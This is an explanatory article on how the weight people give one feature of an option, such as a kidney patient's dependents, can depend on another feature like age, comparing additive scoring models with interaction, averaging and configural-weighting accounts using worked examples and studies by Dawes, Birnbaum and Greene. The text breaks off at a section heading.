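# Context-dependent feature weighting in human moral choices: when one consideration's importance depends on another

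## What it means for one feature's weight to depend on another

Context-dependent feature weighting means that the importance people give to one fact about an option depends on other facts about the same option. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Two participants thought that a patient's child dependents count only when the children are young or when the patient is young, using the patient's age as a stand-in for the children's.

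Researchers often describe moral choices between patients with scoring rules that give each fact a fixed number of points and add the points up. Under such a rule, having dependents adds as many points for a patient of 70 as for a patient of 30, so it is hard to represent the view that the importance of dependents varies with the patient's age. Several research groups have proposed learning scoring rules from people's choices and using them in software that helps to allocate organs, where a rule of the wrong form could misrepresent what people value.

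### Features, scores and models

A feature is one described property of an option, such as a patient's age or number of dependents. Economists and psychologists often call it an attribute. A profile is the full set of feature values that describes one option. In a pairwise comparison, a researcher shows someone two profiles and asks which should be favoured.

Most models of these choices give each profile a score and predict that people will tend to choose the profile with the higher one. A feature's weight is how much a given change in that feature changes the score. In an additive model, each feature contributes to the score independently of the others, and the score is the sum:

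S(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the profile's feature values, and each f is a function of one feature only. These functions may curve or jump. A linear model is an additive model in which every function is a straight line:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a linear model, each weight w is fixed, so the tenth year on a waiting list adds the same amount as the first.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, and different people disagree, so researchers usually predict a probability of choice. The Bradley–Terry model makes that probability a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

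P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses an equivalent form, in which each profile gets a positive number p and the chance of choosing A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The two forms agree when p is e raised to the power S. In the paper's illustration, 100 people compare each pair among three patients, choosing a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. With p fixed at 1.00 for patient a, the best fit is 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which implies choice rates of 64%, 71% and 59%. The match is close but not exact because two free numbers must fit three proportions.

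The Bradley–Terry model covers only the step from scores to choices, not how features produce the scores. Freedman and colleagues estimated scores for eight patient profiles in two ways, first by giving each profile its own free score and then by making the scores a linear function of three features. Only the linear version forces each feature to have the same weight in every profile.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, found a way to state additivity as a condition on choices, without mentioning scores. Take a profile and make a copy with one feature changed, a second copy with a different feature changed, and a third copy with both changes. The condition holds if the choice probabilities between the original and each singly changed copy are enough to work out the probability between the original and the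 doubly changed copy. The researchers proved that this condition, together with three more general ones, yields an additive score. (The general conditions are that the order of presentation does not matter, that comparisons chain together consistently, and that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs somewhere.)

They then relaxed the condition to let some features act as context for the rest. One feature's contribution can then depend on the value of another feature in the same profile, which is called an interaction. In the model they fitted to one real participant's kidney choices, the life years a patient stood to gain counted only if the patient had no dependents.

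### A worked example

Suppose someone scores patients in the following way. A young patient gets 2 points and an old patient gets none. Having dependents adds 1 point if the patient is young and 0 if the patient is old. Five extra years on the waiting list add 0.75 points at any age. Let y, d and t each equal 1 if the patient is young, has dependents, or has waited the extra five years, and 0 otherwise. The score is then:

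S = 2y + yd + 0.75t

The product yd is the interaction. The weight on dependents is y, which is 1 for a young patient and 0 for an old one.

Now compare a patient who has dependents with a patient of the same age who has none but has waited five years longer.

| Ages | Score with dependents | Score with the longer wait | Favoured patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both young | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 | The one with dependents |
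| Both old | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.75 = 0.75 | The one who has waited longer |

No additive model can produce both choices. Let D be the points that dependents add and W the points that five extra years of waiting add. When both patients are young, their points for age cancel, so favouring the patient with dependents requires D to be greater than W. When both are old, their points for age cancel again, so favouring the patient who has waited longer requires W to be greater than D, which contradicts the first requirement. Using nonlinear functions does not help, because both comparisons use the same values for dependents and waiting time.

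Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores in the table give the patient with dependents a 56% chance of being chosen when both patients are young and a 32% chance when both are old. An additive model has to give the same chance in both cases, since the lead is D − W each time. If it were fitted only to these two questions, with equal numbers of answers to each, its best fit would be about 44% for both. It would then wrongly predict that most answers favor the patient with the longer wait when both are young.

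Economists call the general principle behind the contradiction preferential independence. Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, define it for buyers comparing goods with many attributes. A group of attributes is preferentially independent if the buyer's ranking of their values stays the same whatever values the remaining attributes take. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that an additive score can represent a set of preferences only if every group of attributes passes this test. Engel and Wellman think the condition rarely holds in practice. For instance, a buyer of hard drives may care more about access speed when the drive is large.

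They also separate a weak version of the test from a demanding one. The weak version requires each attribute to count in the same direction whatever the rest of the offer, so that more quality is always better. The demanding version also requires trade-offs between attributes to stay the same. Suppose dependents added 0.1 points for an old patient instead of nothing. Dependents, waiting and youth would then always count in a patient's favour, so every feature would pass the weak version. But the choice between the two old patients would still favour the one who had waited longer, by 0.75 to 0.1, and the contradiction would remain. Agreement about whether each feature counts for or against a patient is therefore no evidence that the features add.

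### Measuring the interaction

For two features with two values each, a single number measures the departure from additivity. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, define this interaction contrast for pairs of disease risk factors, and the same arithmetic works for scores:

IC = R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀

R₁₁ is the result when both factors are present, R₁₀ and R₀₁ are the results with only one of them, and R₀₀ is the result with neither. The contrast is zero exactly when each factor has the same effect whether or not the other is present. A positive value means that the two together add more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that they add less. Without any extra waiting, the scores in the example are:

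| | Dependents | No dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 3 | 2 |
| Old | 0 | 0 |

The contrast is 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1. For age and waiting time it is 2.75 − 2 − 0.75 + 0 = 0, so those two features do not interact.

The contrast is symmetric. Dependents add 1 more point to a young patient's score than to an old patient's, which is equivalent to youth adding 1 more point for a patient with dependents (3 points) than for one without (2 points). We cannot tell from the scores alone whether age affects the importance of dependents or the reverse. The interviewees did specify the direction, which is one reason to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

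Interactions do not always reverse a choice. If five extra years of waiting added 1.5 points, the patient who had waited longer would win in both pairs, and an additive model could predict both winners. The contrast between age and dependents would still be 1, but it would show only in the probabilities. The patient with dependents would be chosen 38% of the time among the young and 18% among the old. This weaker evidence needs more care, partly because the size of an interaction, and sometimes its presence, depends on the scale of measurement. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains this for medical risks.

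Many studies report main effects, meaning the effect of one feature averaged over the values of the others. With equal numbers of young and old patients, the main effect of dependents in the example is 0.5 points, below the 0.75 for waiting. If 80% of the patients are young, the effect of dependents rises to 0.8 and overtakes waiting, even though nobody's values have changed. When features interact, a ranking of their average importance depends partly on which profiles the researcher chose to show.

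### What can look like an interaction

A feature's effect can be curved or stepped without depending on any other feature. Three of the kidney interviewees cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. A linear model cannot represent this, but an additive model can, by giving 0 points for no dependents and 1 point for one or more, whatever the patient's age. A threshold on a feature's own value therefore violates linearity but not additivity, although Keswani and colleagues count thresholds among the violations of additivity.

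Sometimes a feature seems to matter more or less because of the rival option. One interviewee reported putting more weight on waiting time in a comparison where the two patients were closer on dependents and expected life years. The weight may not have changed, however. Waiting time may have decided the choice because little else separated the patients, which happens in any additive model. If the weight did change with the rival's values, this would go beyond an interaction between features, because a profile would no longer have a score of its own. In the worked example, each patient's score stays the same whoever the other patient is.

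Differences between people can also look like an interaction when answers are pooled. Some interviewees thought dependents relevant and others did not. Suppose half of a survey's respondents always put dependents above waiting, and the other half always do the reverse. If everyone answers for both young and old patients, the vote splits evenly at both ages and no interaction appears. But if the first half see only young patients and the second half only old ones, the pooled answers reproduce the reversal in the table, although no respondent's weights depend on age. Pooling can also hide interactions. If one person adds a point for dependents only when patients are young, and another only when they are old, the average is half a point at both ages and the contrast is zero. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant because moral judgments vary so much between people.

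The wording of a question can also change answers, even when every feature value is held fixed. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research on economic preferences, in which people who choose between two profiles make different trade-offs from people who fill in a missing value to make the profiles equal. If a survey used one format for young patients and the other for old patients, a difference caused by the format would look like an effect of age. Small cues could matter too, such as the interview script's use of "young children or elderly parents" as examples of dependents for participants who had not raised the subject, which may have nudged some of them to ask how old the dependents were. To show an interaction, a researcher has to vary the features and keep the question the same.

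### Three accounts of how people combine features

Researchers disagree about how people make these choices. One account is that people give each feature a roughly fixed weight and add up the results, so that departures from additivity are small or come from how researchers measure choices. Another is that the weights shift with the rest of the profile, as they do in the worked example. Psychologists have built models of this kind, and some philosophers hold a related view about moral reasons. A third account is that people often follow rules instead of weighing features. One such rule would be to favour the patient with dependents if both are young, and the one who has waited longer if both are old.

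That rule gives the same two answers as the scores in the table, so these two comparisons cannot show whether someone is using shifting weights or the rule. A comparison with a longer wait could show the difference. If each further five years adds another 0.75 points, a young patient with no dependents who has waited 15 extra years scores 4.25 and outscores the young patient with dependents, who has 3. Someone who follows the rule would favour the patient with dependents however long the other had waited.

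## The case for fixed weights that add up

The idea of deciding by adding up weighted reasons is much older than the software that now uses it. A well-known early statement is Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to the English chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on an important decision. Franklin thought such decisions were hard mainly because the reasons for and against do not all come to mind at once. He divided half a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, and filled them in over several days. He then estimated the weight of each reason and struck out the ones that balanced. If one reason in favour seemed equal to two against, he crossed out all three. What remained showed which side was heavier. Franklin called this "moral or prudential algebra", though he admitted that reasons cannot be weighed as precisely as algebraic quantities.

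Crossing out reasons in this way makes sense only if the remaining ones keep their weight once the others are gone, so Franklin was assuming additivity within a single decision. But he estimated the weights anew for each decision. Someone using his method on the two pairs of patients in the worked example could give dependents 1 point when both patients are young and 0 when both are old, and would choose correctly in both cases. A scoring rule also requires the same weights to work in every case. Some philosophers reject this assumption for moral reasons, and the best evidence for it comes from psychologists' research on prediction.

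### Simple sums against expert judgment

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared experts' predictions with those of linear models. A proper linear model has the weights that best fit the outcome, usually found by regression. An improper one gets its weights in some other way, such as making them all equal. In one case, the outcome was how highly the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated its graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of .19 with the later ones, although only 23 of the 111 students could be used for that comparison. A regression on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38 when tested on students outside the data used to fit it. Simply adding the three features with equal weights reached .48. (Dawes first put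 the features on a common scale, since otherwise test scores in the hundreds would swamp grades between 3 and 4.)

Dawes reports the same comparison for five tasks. The figures are correlations between the predictions and the true outcomes:

| Task | Human judges | Linear model of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
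| Psychosis or neurosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

For the second column of figures, researchers fitted a linear model to each judge's predictions and used the model in place of the judge. The models did better than the judges on average in all five tasks. One explanation is that a model follows the judge's policy without the judge's inconsistency. But random weights did about as well, as long as each feature counted in the right direction, and equal weights did better still, so the judges' particular weights added little. In an earlier paper, Dawes and Bernard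 Corrigan had written that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". Dawes concluded from the results that people are good at choosing which features matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

Dawes's smallest model subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Among 42 couples, the result was positive for 28 of the 30 happy ones and for none of the 12 unhappy ones. The writer Tim Harford retold this example in 2026, in *The surprising power of simple predictions*. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from such research that experts would sometimes do better to rely on a formula that a bright child could calculate.

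This is good evidence against relying on unaided judgment, but weaker evidence against interactions, because Dawes compared sums with people, not with formulas that include interactions. The tasks also had an outcome to check against, such as a student's grades. When a model of someone's predictions leaves out an exception they made and comes closer to the real grades, the exception was probably a mistake. But if someone says that dependents should not count for old patients, no later outcome could show whether this was a mistake or a principle.

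### The flat maximum

Dawes attributes the success of random weights to the flat maximum of linear models, which means that near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the predictions. Suppose two features, X and Y, are uncorrelated and equally spread out. One model scores each case as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y, so they disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of the features. Their scores still have a correlation of .80. If X and Y have a correlation of .5 with each other, the correlation between the scores rises to .93, because a case that is high on one feature tends to be high on the other.

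The effect depends on the cases. If X and Y correlate at −.5, the two models' scores correlate at only .50. Survey designers can easily produce a negative correlation like this, since a comparison is most informative when each patient is better on a different feature. Even if the models' scores correlate at .80, the models would choose different winners in about one random pair in five, assuming the features follow a normal distribution.

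Because of the flat maximum, many sets of weights predict about equally well. This is convenient for someone who only wants to predict grades, but it makes accurate predictions poor evidence that the weights match what people value.

The ellipse task shows that a sum can also closely approximate a formula made entirely of interactions. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. No feature contributes anything on its own, yet the equally weighted sum of the three had a correlation of .97 with the true values. The sum and the formula have the same correlation when i, j and k each take the values 1 to 5 equally often, but a correlation of zero when the values run from −2 to 2 instead.

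With positive values, a higher i always raises the total, and j and k affect only the size of the increase. A higher i can raise or lower the total when the values fall on both sides of zero. Dawes says linear models work well when each feature can be scaled so that more of it predicts more of the outcome, whatever the values of the others. Many moral features probably meet this condition, which is close to the weak version of preferential independence. Where they do, a sum should fit well even if a feature's importance varies.

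### Why the wrong model fits the example

Leaving waiting time aside, the four kinds of patient in the example have scores of 0, 0, 2 and 3. The additive model that comes closest to these scores gives 2.5 points for youth and 0.5 for dependents, starting from −0.25:

| Patient | True score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Old, no dependents | 0 | −0.25 |
| Old, dependents | 0 | 0.25 |
| Young, no dependents | 2 | 2.25 |
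| Young, dependents | 3 | 2.75 |

No score is off by more than a quarter of a point. The usual measure of fit is the share of the variance that a model explains, calculated from the squared distances between the scores and their mean. Here the mean is 1.25 and the squared distances add up to 6.75. The main effect of age accounts for 6.25 of this, the main effect of dependents for 0.25 and the interaction for the remaining 0.25. The two main effects together explain 6.5 / 6.75, or about 96% of the variance.

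That is an excellent model for many purposes. It correctly predicts which patient people will choose whenever one is young and the other is old, and a researcher with noisy data could easily miss its errors. It is also accurate enough for a quick forecast of choices between randomly drawn patients.

But the model gives every patient with dependents half a point, when the true weight is 1 point for the young and 0 for the old. Under Bradley–Terry, it therefore predicts that a patient with dependents will be chosen over an otherwise identical patient 62% of the time at either age. The true figures are 73% for the young and 50% for the old.

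The 96% figure is high mainly because age matters so much in this example. Age alone explains 93% of the variance, while dependents and the interaction each add the same amount, less than 4 percentage points. Anyone who dismisses the interaction as too small to matter would also have to dismiss dependents. The additive model explains only half of the variance between patients of the same age, so it fits poorly on the point in dispute, which is how much dependents matter at different ages.

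### How additive scoring became standard

Additive models of moral choice became common partly because they work with very large datasets. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Each option has 23 features, including the number of people of each type and whether they are crossing legally. The researchers fitted a linear model to each visitor's answers, using a normal curve where the Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic one. They then averaged the visitors' weights, and the system chooses the option that scores highest with those averages. Freedman and colleagues' linear model of choices between eight kidney patients dates from the same period.

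Noothigattu and colleagues chose linear scores to illustrate a more general method, because such scores make it feasible to fit millions of models and combine them by averaging. They did not argue that moral features really add up, and their tests do not show whether features interact. In a simulation with ten features, 100 comparisons per voter were enough to identify the right winner among five options 92% of the time, but the simulated voters were built to have linear preferences. On the real data, the averaged weights agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98% of two-option choices. This shows that averaging lost little, but it does not test for interactions, because both sides of the comparison assumed linear scores. A related project on food donations, which Noothigattu and colleagues cite, is more relevant. Many of its participants answered as many as 100 questions, and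 the models fitted to them predicted about 90% of choices. That is strong evidence that such models are useful, although the worked example shows how a model can predict most choices and still be wrong about one feature.

A second route was conjoint analysis, a survey method that market researchers have used since the 1970s. Respondents choose between profiles whose features vary at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, brought a version of the method to political science. In one of their surveys, 311 respondents judged 1,733 pairs of presidential candidates described by eight features, which can combine into 186,624 profiles. With so few answers per profile, the researchers could not study each combination separately, so they estimated how much changing one feature alters a profile's chance of being chosen, averaged over its other features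 and its rival's features. They call this the average marginal component effect.

Earlier conjoint studies often assumed that features do not interact. The average effect does not require that assumption, and Hainmueller and colleagues also define a measure of how far one feature's effect depends on another. But the average can mislead readers who apply it to every profile. If patients in the worked example face randomly drawn rivals, with all four kinds equally common, having dependents raises a young patient's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points and does not change an old patient's. The average effect, about 8 points, is correct but describes neither group. Because the average depends on the mix of profiles, Hainmueller and colleagues advise researchers to state and justify the mix, and warn that a badly chosen one could exaggerate an effect. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze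 Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) defends the average as a meaningful summary of many voters' preferences. That is reasonable, but an accurate summary of preferences can still be a poor rule for individual cases.

Psychologists who study treatment priority have used the Bradley–Terry model in a similar way. Keh, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *The Allocation of a Scarce Medical Resource*, asked 99 British and Singaporean participants to choose one kidney patient from each of 60 pairs. The patients differed in drinking, smoking, body weight, exercise, diet and gender, and the researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave each factor. Smoking had the largest effect, at 1.06 standard deviations, followed by drinking at 0.83, exercise at 0.60 and body weight at 0.53. Diet and gender had no significant effect.

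The study's hypotheses included interactions only between a factor and the participant's nationality. The researchers found that participants who gave drinking a large penalty also tended to give smoking a large one. This pattern describes differences between participants and doesn't show whether drinking counts for more when the patient also smokes. Keh and colleagues caution that a factor's importance may change when a patient has several unhealthy habits.

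### Fewer weights, simpler reasons, easier averages

An additive model needs only one weight per feature. With six features, including an interaction for every pair would add 15 weights to the original six. With Moral Machine's 23 features, it would add 253, and the average visitor answered only about 14 questions. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 observations per feature before trusting regression weights over equal ones. That advice concerns numerical outcomes, so it applies only roughly to choices, but even the study of lifestyle and kidneys had just ten answers per weight. With so little data, a model with many interactions could easily fit noise in people's answers instead of the principles behind them.

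However, a researcher does not need to include every pair, and could add only the interactions that people mention in interviews, such as the one between age and dependents. More answers would make a larger model's estimates more stable, but an additive model fitted to the worked example would still give dependents the same weight at every age. Researchers have begun to use real moral choices to test which error is worse in practice.

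Additive rules are also easy to explain. A patient can see how many points each feature earned and check the sum. Dawes also thought consistency was a matter of fairness. If a committee admits a low-scoring applicant because of some special talent, it rejects a higher-scoring one who might have shown an equal talent if anyone had looked. This is a good reason to fix a rule in advance, but a fixed rule can contain an interaction. "Dependents count only if the patient is young" is one short sentence, and it applies to everyone alike. Under an additive rule, an old patient might get half a point for having dependents, which is easy to follow but misrepresents the view the rule is meant to capture. Explanations get harder as interactions multiply, so this argument supports using few interactions rather than none.

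Finally, sums make it easier to combine the views of people who disagree. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over whether the police should adopt hollow-point bullets. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. This led to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. But a bullet that is better in both respects scores higher than the old one under any positive weights, so we can learn little from the case about choices in which every option is worse in some way.

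When the trade-offs are real, the usual method is to average people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did. This can still work when features interact. The score in the worked example, 2y + yd + 0.75t, is a weighted sum if we treat the product yd as a separate feature, and the weight on yd can be averaged like any other.

The more serious objection is to averaging itself. Suppose that 60% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −1. The average is 0.2, so the majority gets its way in every comparison decided by that feature. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show that average weights can leave a minority with almost no influence over a long run of decisions. They propose treating each person's weights as a direction and choosing the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. They prove that, under certain assumptions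 about the options, a group that is 30% of the population would then agree with at least 30% of the pairwise rankings.

On three datasets of real preferences, including Moral Machine's, all the methods did about equally well because the participants' weights were fairly similar. When Baharav and colleagues selected participants who disagreed more, the new method did much better than averaging. The best results came from a voting method that isn't limited to one fixed set of weights and can adjust to each batch of options. The researchers still see a reason to prefer fixed linear rules, which let everyone know in advance which weights will apply.

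## The psychological case for weights that shift with the profile

Dawes compared people's predictions with sums, while other psychologists of the period asked whether people's own judgments follow a sum. Norman Anderson, an American psychologist who developed information integration theory, was one of the first to test this systematically. His theory divides a judgment into three steps. People give each piece of information a value and a weight, combine these into one impression, and turn the impression into an answer, such as a number on a rating scale.

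### Averaging instead of adding

Anderson proposed that people often combine information by averaging:

J = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

J is the judgment, each v is the value of one piece of information and each w is its weight. In studies of moral judgment, the pieces of information are usually things a person has done, so each deed is a feature of that person's profile. Many versions also include an initial impression, or what people think of someone before they learn anything about them.

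Suppose the initial impression has a value of 0 and a weight of 1, and every deed also has a weight of 1. Someone who has done one very good deed, worth 9 points, gets a judgment of (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5. If we then learn that the person also did a mildly good deed, worth 3 points, the judgment falls to (0 + 9 + 3) / 3 = 4.

| Deeds | Sum | Average, including the initial impression |
|---|---|---|
| One worth 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
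| One worth 9 and one worth 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Two worth 9 | 18 | 6 |

Under adding, every good deed helps. Under averaging, a deed helps only if its value is above the current judgment.

A deed's effective weight is its share of the total weight. The first deed's own weight, w, stays at 1, but its share falls from a half when it is the only deed to a third when there are two, so it matters less once people know more about the person.

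This kind of dependence disappears if every profile lists the same features and each feature keeps the same weight. The total weight is then the same for every profile, and averaging becomes an additive model on a different scale. Most surveys about patients list the same features in every profile, such as age and number of dependents, so averaging can produce an interaction there only if a feature's weight depends on its value.

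Suppose a minor wrong has a value of −2 and a weight of 1, while a serious wrong has a value of −8 and a weight of 3. Leaving out the initial impression, a person with two minor wrongs gets −2, a person with one of each gets (−2 − 24) / 4 = −6.5, and a person with two serious wrongs gets −8. Replacing a minor wrong with a serious one lowers the judgment by 4.5 points if the other wrong is minor, but by only 1.5 if the other is serious.

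### The test for parallel lines

Anderson used factorial designs, which pair every value of one feature with every value of another, to find out which rule people use. The researcher plots the average judgments with the second feature along the horizontal axis and a separate line for each value of the first. If people add, changing the first feature changes the judgment by the same amount at every value of the second, so the lines are parallel. With two values per feature, the lines are parallel exactly when the interaction contrast is zero. In the example above, the lines are not parallel, because the same replacement lowers the average judgment by 4.5 points on one line and 1.5 on the other.

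The test also assumes that ratings are a linear function of people's underlying impressions. Otherwise, adding need not produce parallel lines. Anderson took parallel lines as support for both adding and linear ratings. Lines that are not parallel are harder to interpret, because a bounded scale can bend them even when people add.

Adding and averaging with equal weights also both produce parallel lines. To tell them apart, a researcher has to leave out some information and see how the judgment changes when it is put back, as with the mildly good deed.

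### When the worst deed counts for more

Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, applied the test to pairs of bad deeds. In the first experiment, 81 students rated 16 deeds one at a time on a nine-point scale where lower numbers are worse. The average ratings ran from 8.79 for keeping a dime found in a telephone booth to 1.95 for poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barks. Then 100 other students judged "how wrong that pair of actions would be" for 25 pairs, made by combining five deeds with five others. In a second experiment, 38 students judged 64 pairs, made by combining eight deeds with eight.

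The lines were not parallel in either experiment. In the first, they spread apart as the second deed became milder, and 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern in their individual answers. Making one deed milder improved the judgment much less if the other deed was serious. The pattern remained after several checks on whether the response scale could have caused it.

Birnbaum explained the results with a range model. It starts with the average of the two deeds and subtracts an amount that grows with the gap between them. The additive model's squared errors were more than twice the range model's.

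A simplified version shows why subtracting the gap amounts to shifting the weights. Let the judgment of deeds a and b be:

J = (a + b) / 2 − 0.2 × |a − b|

If a is the worse deed, the formula becomes 0.7a + 0.3b, so the worse deed always has 70% of the weight. A deed worth 5 therefore has a weight of 0.3 next to a deed worth 2, but 0.7 next to a deed worth 8. Psychologists call this configural weighting, because a feature's weight depends on how its value compares with the others in the profile.

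Configural weighting is hard to distinguish from averaging with weights that depend only on each deed's own value. Suppose serious, moderate and minor wrongs have weights of 3, 2 and 1. A moderate wrong then has 40% of the total weight next to a serious one and 67% next to a minor one, close to the configural model's 30% and 70%. Birnbaum accepted that the existing data could not clearly separate the two ideas. A simple model with value-dependent weights did as well as the range model in the first experiment but worse in the second.

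The worse deed may get extra weight for several reasons. Birnbaum suggested that serious wrongs may call for a response, such as punishment, or may tell us more about someone because they are rarer. People may also have a more precise idea of how bad a serious wrong is. If so, a judgment meant to fit both deeds will fall closer to the serious one.

Two years later, Dwight Riskey and Birnbaum mixed good deeds with bad ones and asked how commendable or reprehensible someone who had done all of them would be. According to a summary in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the worst deed dominated, and good deeds only partly made up for it. Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum (1992) likewise report that people consider someone who has done a very bad deed immoral even if they have also done several very good ones.

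This is hard to reconcile with adding or equal averaging. If the bad deed is worth −8, a single good deed worth 10 brings the sum to 2 and the average to 1, so the overall judgment is positive. But if the worst deed always has 70% of the weight, the judgment is 0.7 × −8 + 0.3 × 10 = −2.6. It stays at −2.6 however many more good deeds worth 10 are added, provided all the good deeds share the remaining 30%.

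Configural weighting also appears outside moral judgment. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked people whether they would accept a COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. Each description gave one, two or all three of these features, to distinguish averaging from adding. The answers ruled out both adding and averaging with constant weights. A configural model that put extra weight on the lowest-valued feature did better.

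The same process could produce an interaction between a patient's age and dependents. Suppose being young and having dependents are each worth 8 points, while being old and having no dependents are each worth 2. If the lower value gets 70% of the weight and the higher value gets 30%, having dependents raises an old patient's score from 2 to 3.8 and a young patient's from 3.8 to 8. Dependents would count for more when the patient is young, as two of the kidney interviewees thought they should.

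But those interviewees had a specific reason, the likely age of the children. Configural weighting is a general tendency, so it should affect other pairs of features similarly, such as dependents and waiting time. If researchers found an interaction between age and dependents but none between dependents and waiting time, the children's likely age would be a better explanation than configural weighting.

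### A good fit with the wrong rule

Despite the interactions, the additive model fitted Birnbaum's data very well. Its predictions correlated .94 with the average judgments in the first experiment and .95 in the second. Birnbaum considered this good enough for practical prediction but warned that it did not establish how people combine deeds. Any model in which a worse deed leads to a worse judgment will correlate highly with the data. The test of the rule is whether the model's errors show a pattern, which they should not if the rule is right.

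A hypothetical example shows how weak a test the correlation is. Suppose five deeds have values from 1 to 5, and a judge rates all 25 ordered pairs with 70% of the weight on the worse deed. The sum of the two values correlates at .97 with these ratings. If the judge considers only the worse deed, the correlation is still .86, and the sum explains 74% of the variance.

Birnbaum's experiments are more direct evidence about moral judgment than Dawes's ellipse task, because the additive model failed in a consistent way with real people. However, participants rated how wrong something was rather than choosing between two claimants, and every feature was a misdeed.

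### Pushing someone on purpose

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, found an interaction between two features of an action. They started with the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him is wrong, although most approve of diverting a trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five.

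The researchers suspected that part of the difference came from what they call personal force. An action involves personal force if the agent's muscles produce the force that acts on the victim, as when pushing someone by hand or with a pole. In a first experiment, people found it less acceptable to push the man with a pole than to drop him through a trap door by pressing a switch. Using hands instead of a pole made no significant difference. But in every version, the man's body was the means of stopping the trolley, so the experiment could not show whether personal force matters when the harm is a side effect.

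A second experiment separated the two features. Each of 366 people read one of four stories about saving five workers at the cost of one life:

- The trolley goes onto a loop of track, where hitting a man stops it. The harm is a means, without personal force.
- The trolley goes onto the same loop, where a heavy weight stops it, but a man is standing in front of the weight. The harm is a side effect, without personal force.
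- The agent has to push a man off a narrow bridge to reach a switch in time. The researchers count the push as intended harm, with personal force.
- The agent runs across the same bridge to the switch and knocks the man off by colliding with him. The harm is a side effect, with personal force.

People rated the deliberate push as less acceptable than each of the other three actions, which did not differ significantly from one another. Personal force therefore mattered only when the harm was intended. The researchers gave each story to a different group, so they compared groups rather than one person's answers across stories. The interaction was also small, explaining about 2% of the variance left after the other effects.

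With one story per combination, some other detail of the deliberate push could have caused the result. Greene and colleagues therefore reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory):

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |

Personal force lowered the average rating by 0.66 when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect, the rating was 0.28 higher with personal force, a difference that could easily be chance. The interaction contrast is (2.92 − 3.58) − (4.53 − 4.25) = −0.94. The main effect of personal force is only about −0.19, so reporting it alone would have suggested that personal force hardly matters. However, only three of the 19 dilemmas combined personal force with harm as a means.

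Later work partly supports the finding. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) tested 46 dilemmas and found that judgments depended on personal force, intention, two other factors, and interactions among the four. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments in 45 countries. Personal force mattered in every group of countries. Its interaction with intention appeared in the United States and other Western countries, but the evidence from Eastern and Southern countries was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

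### Do shifting weights stay consistent?

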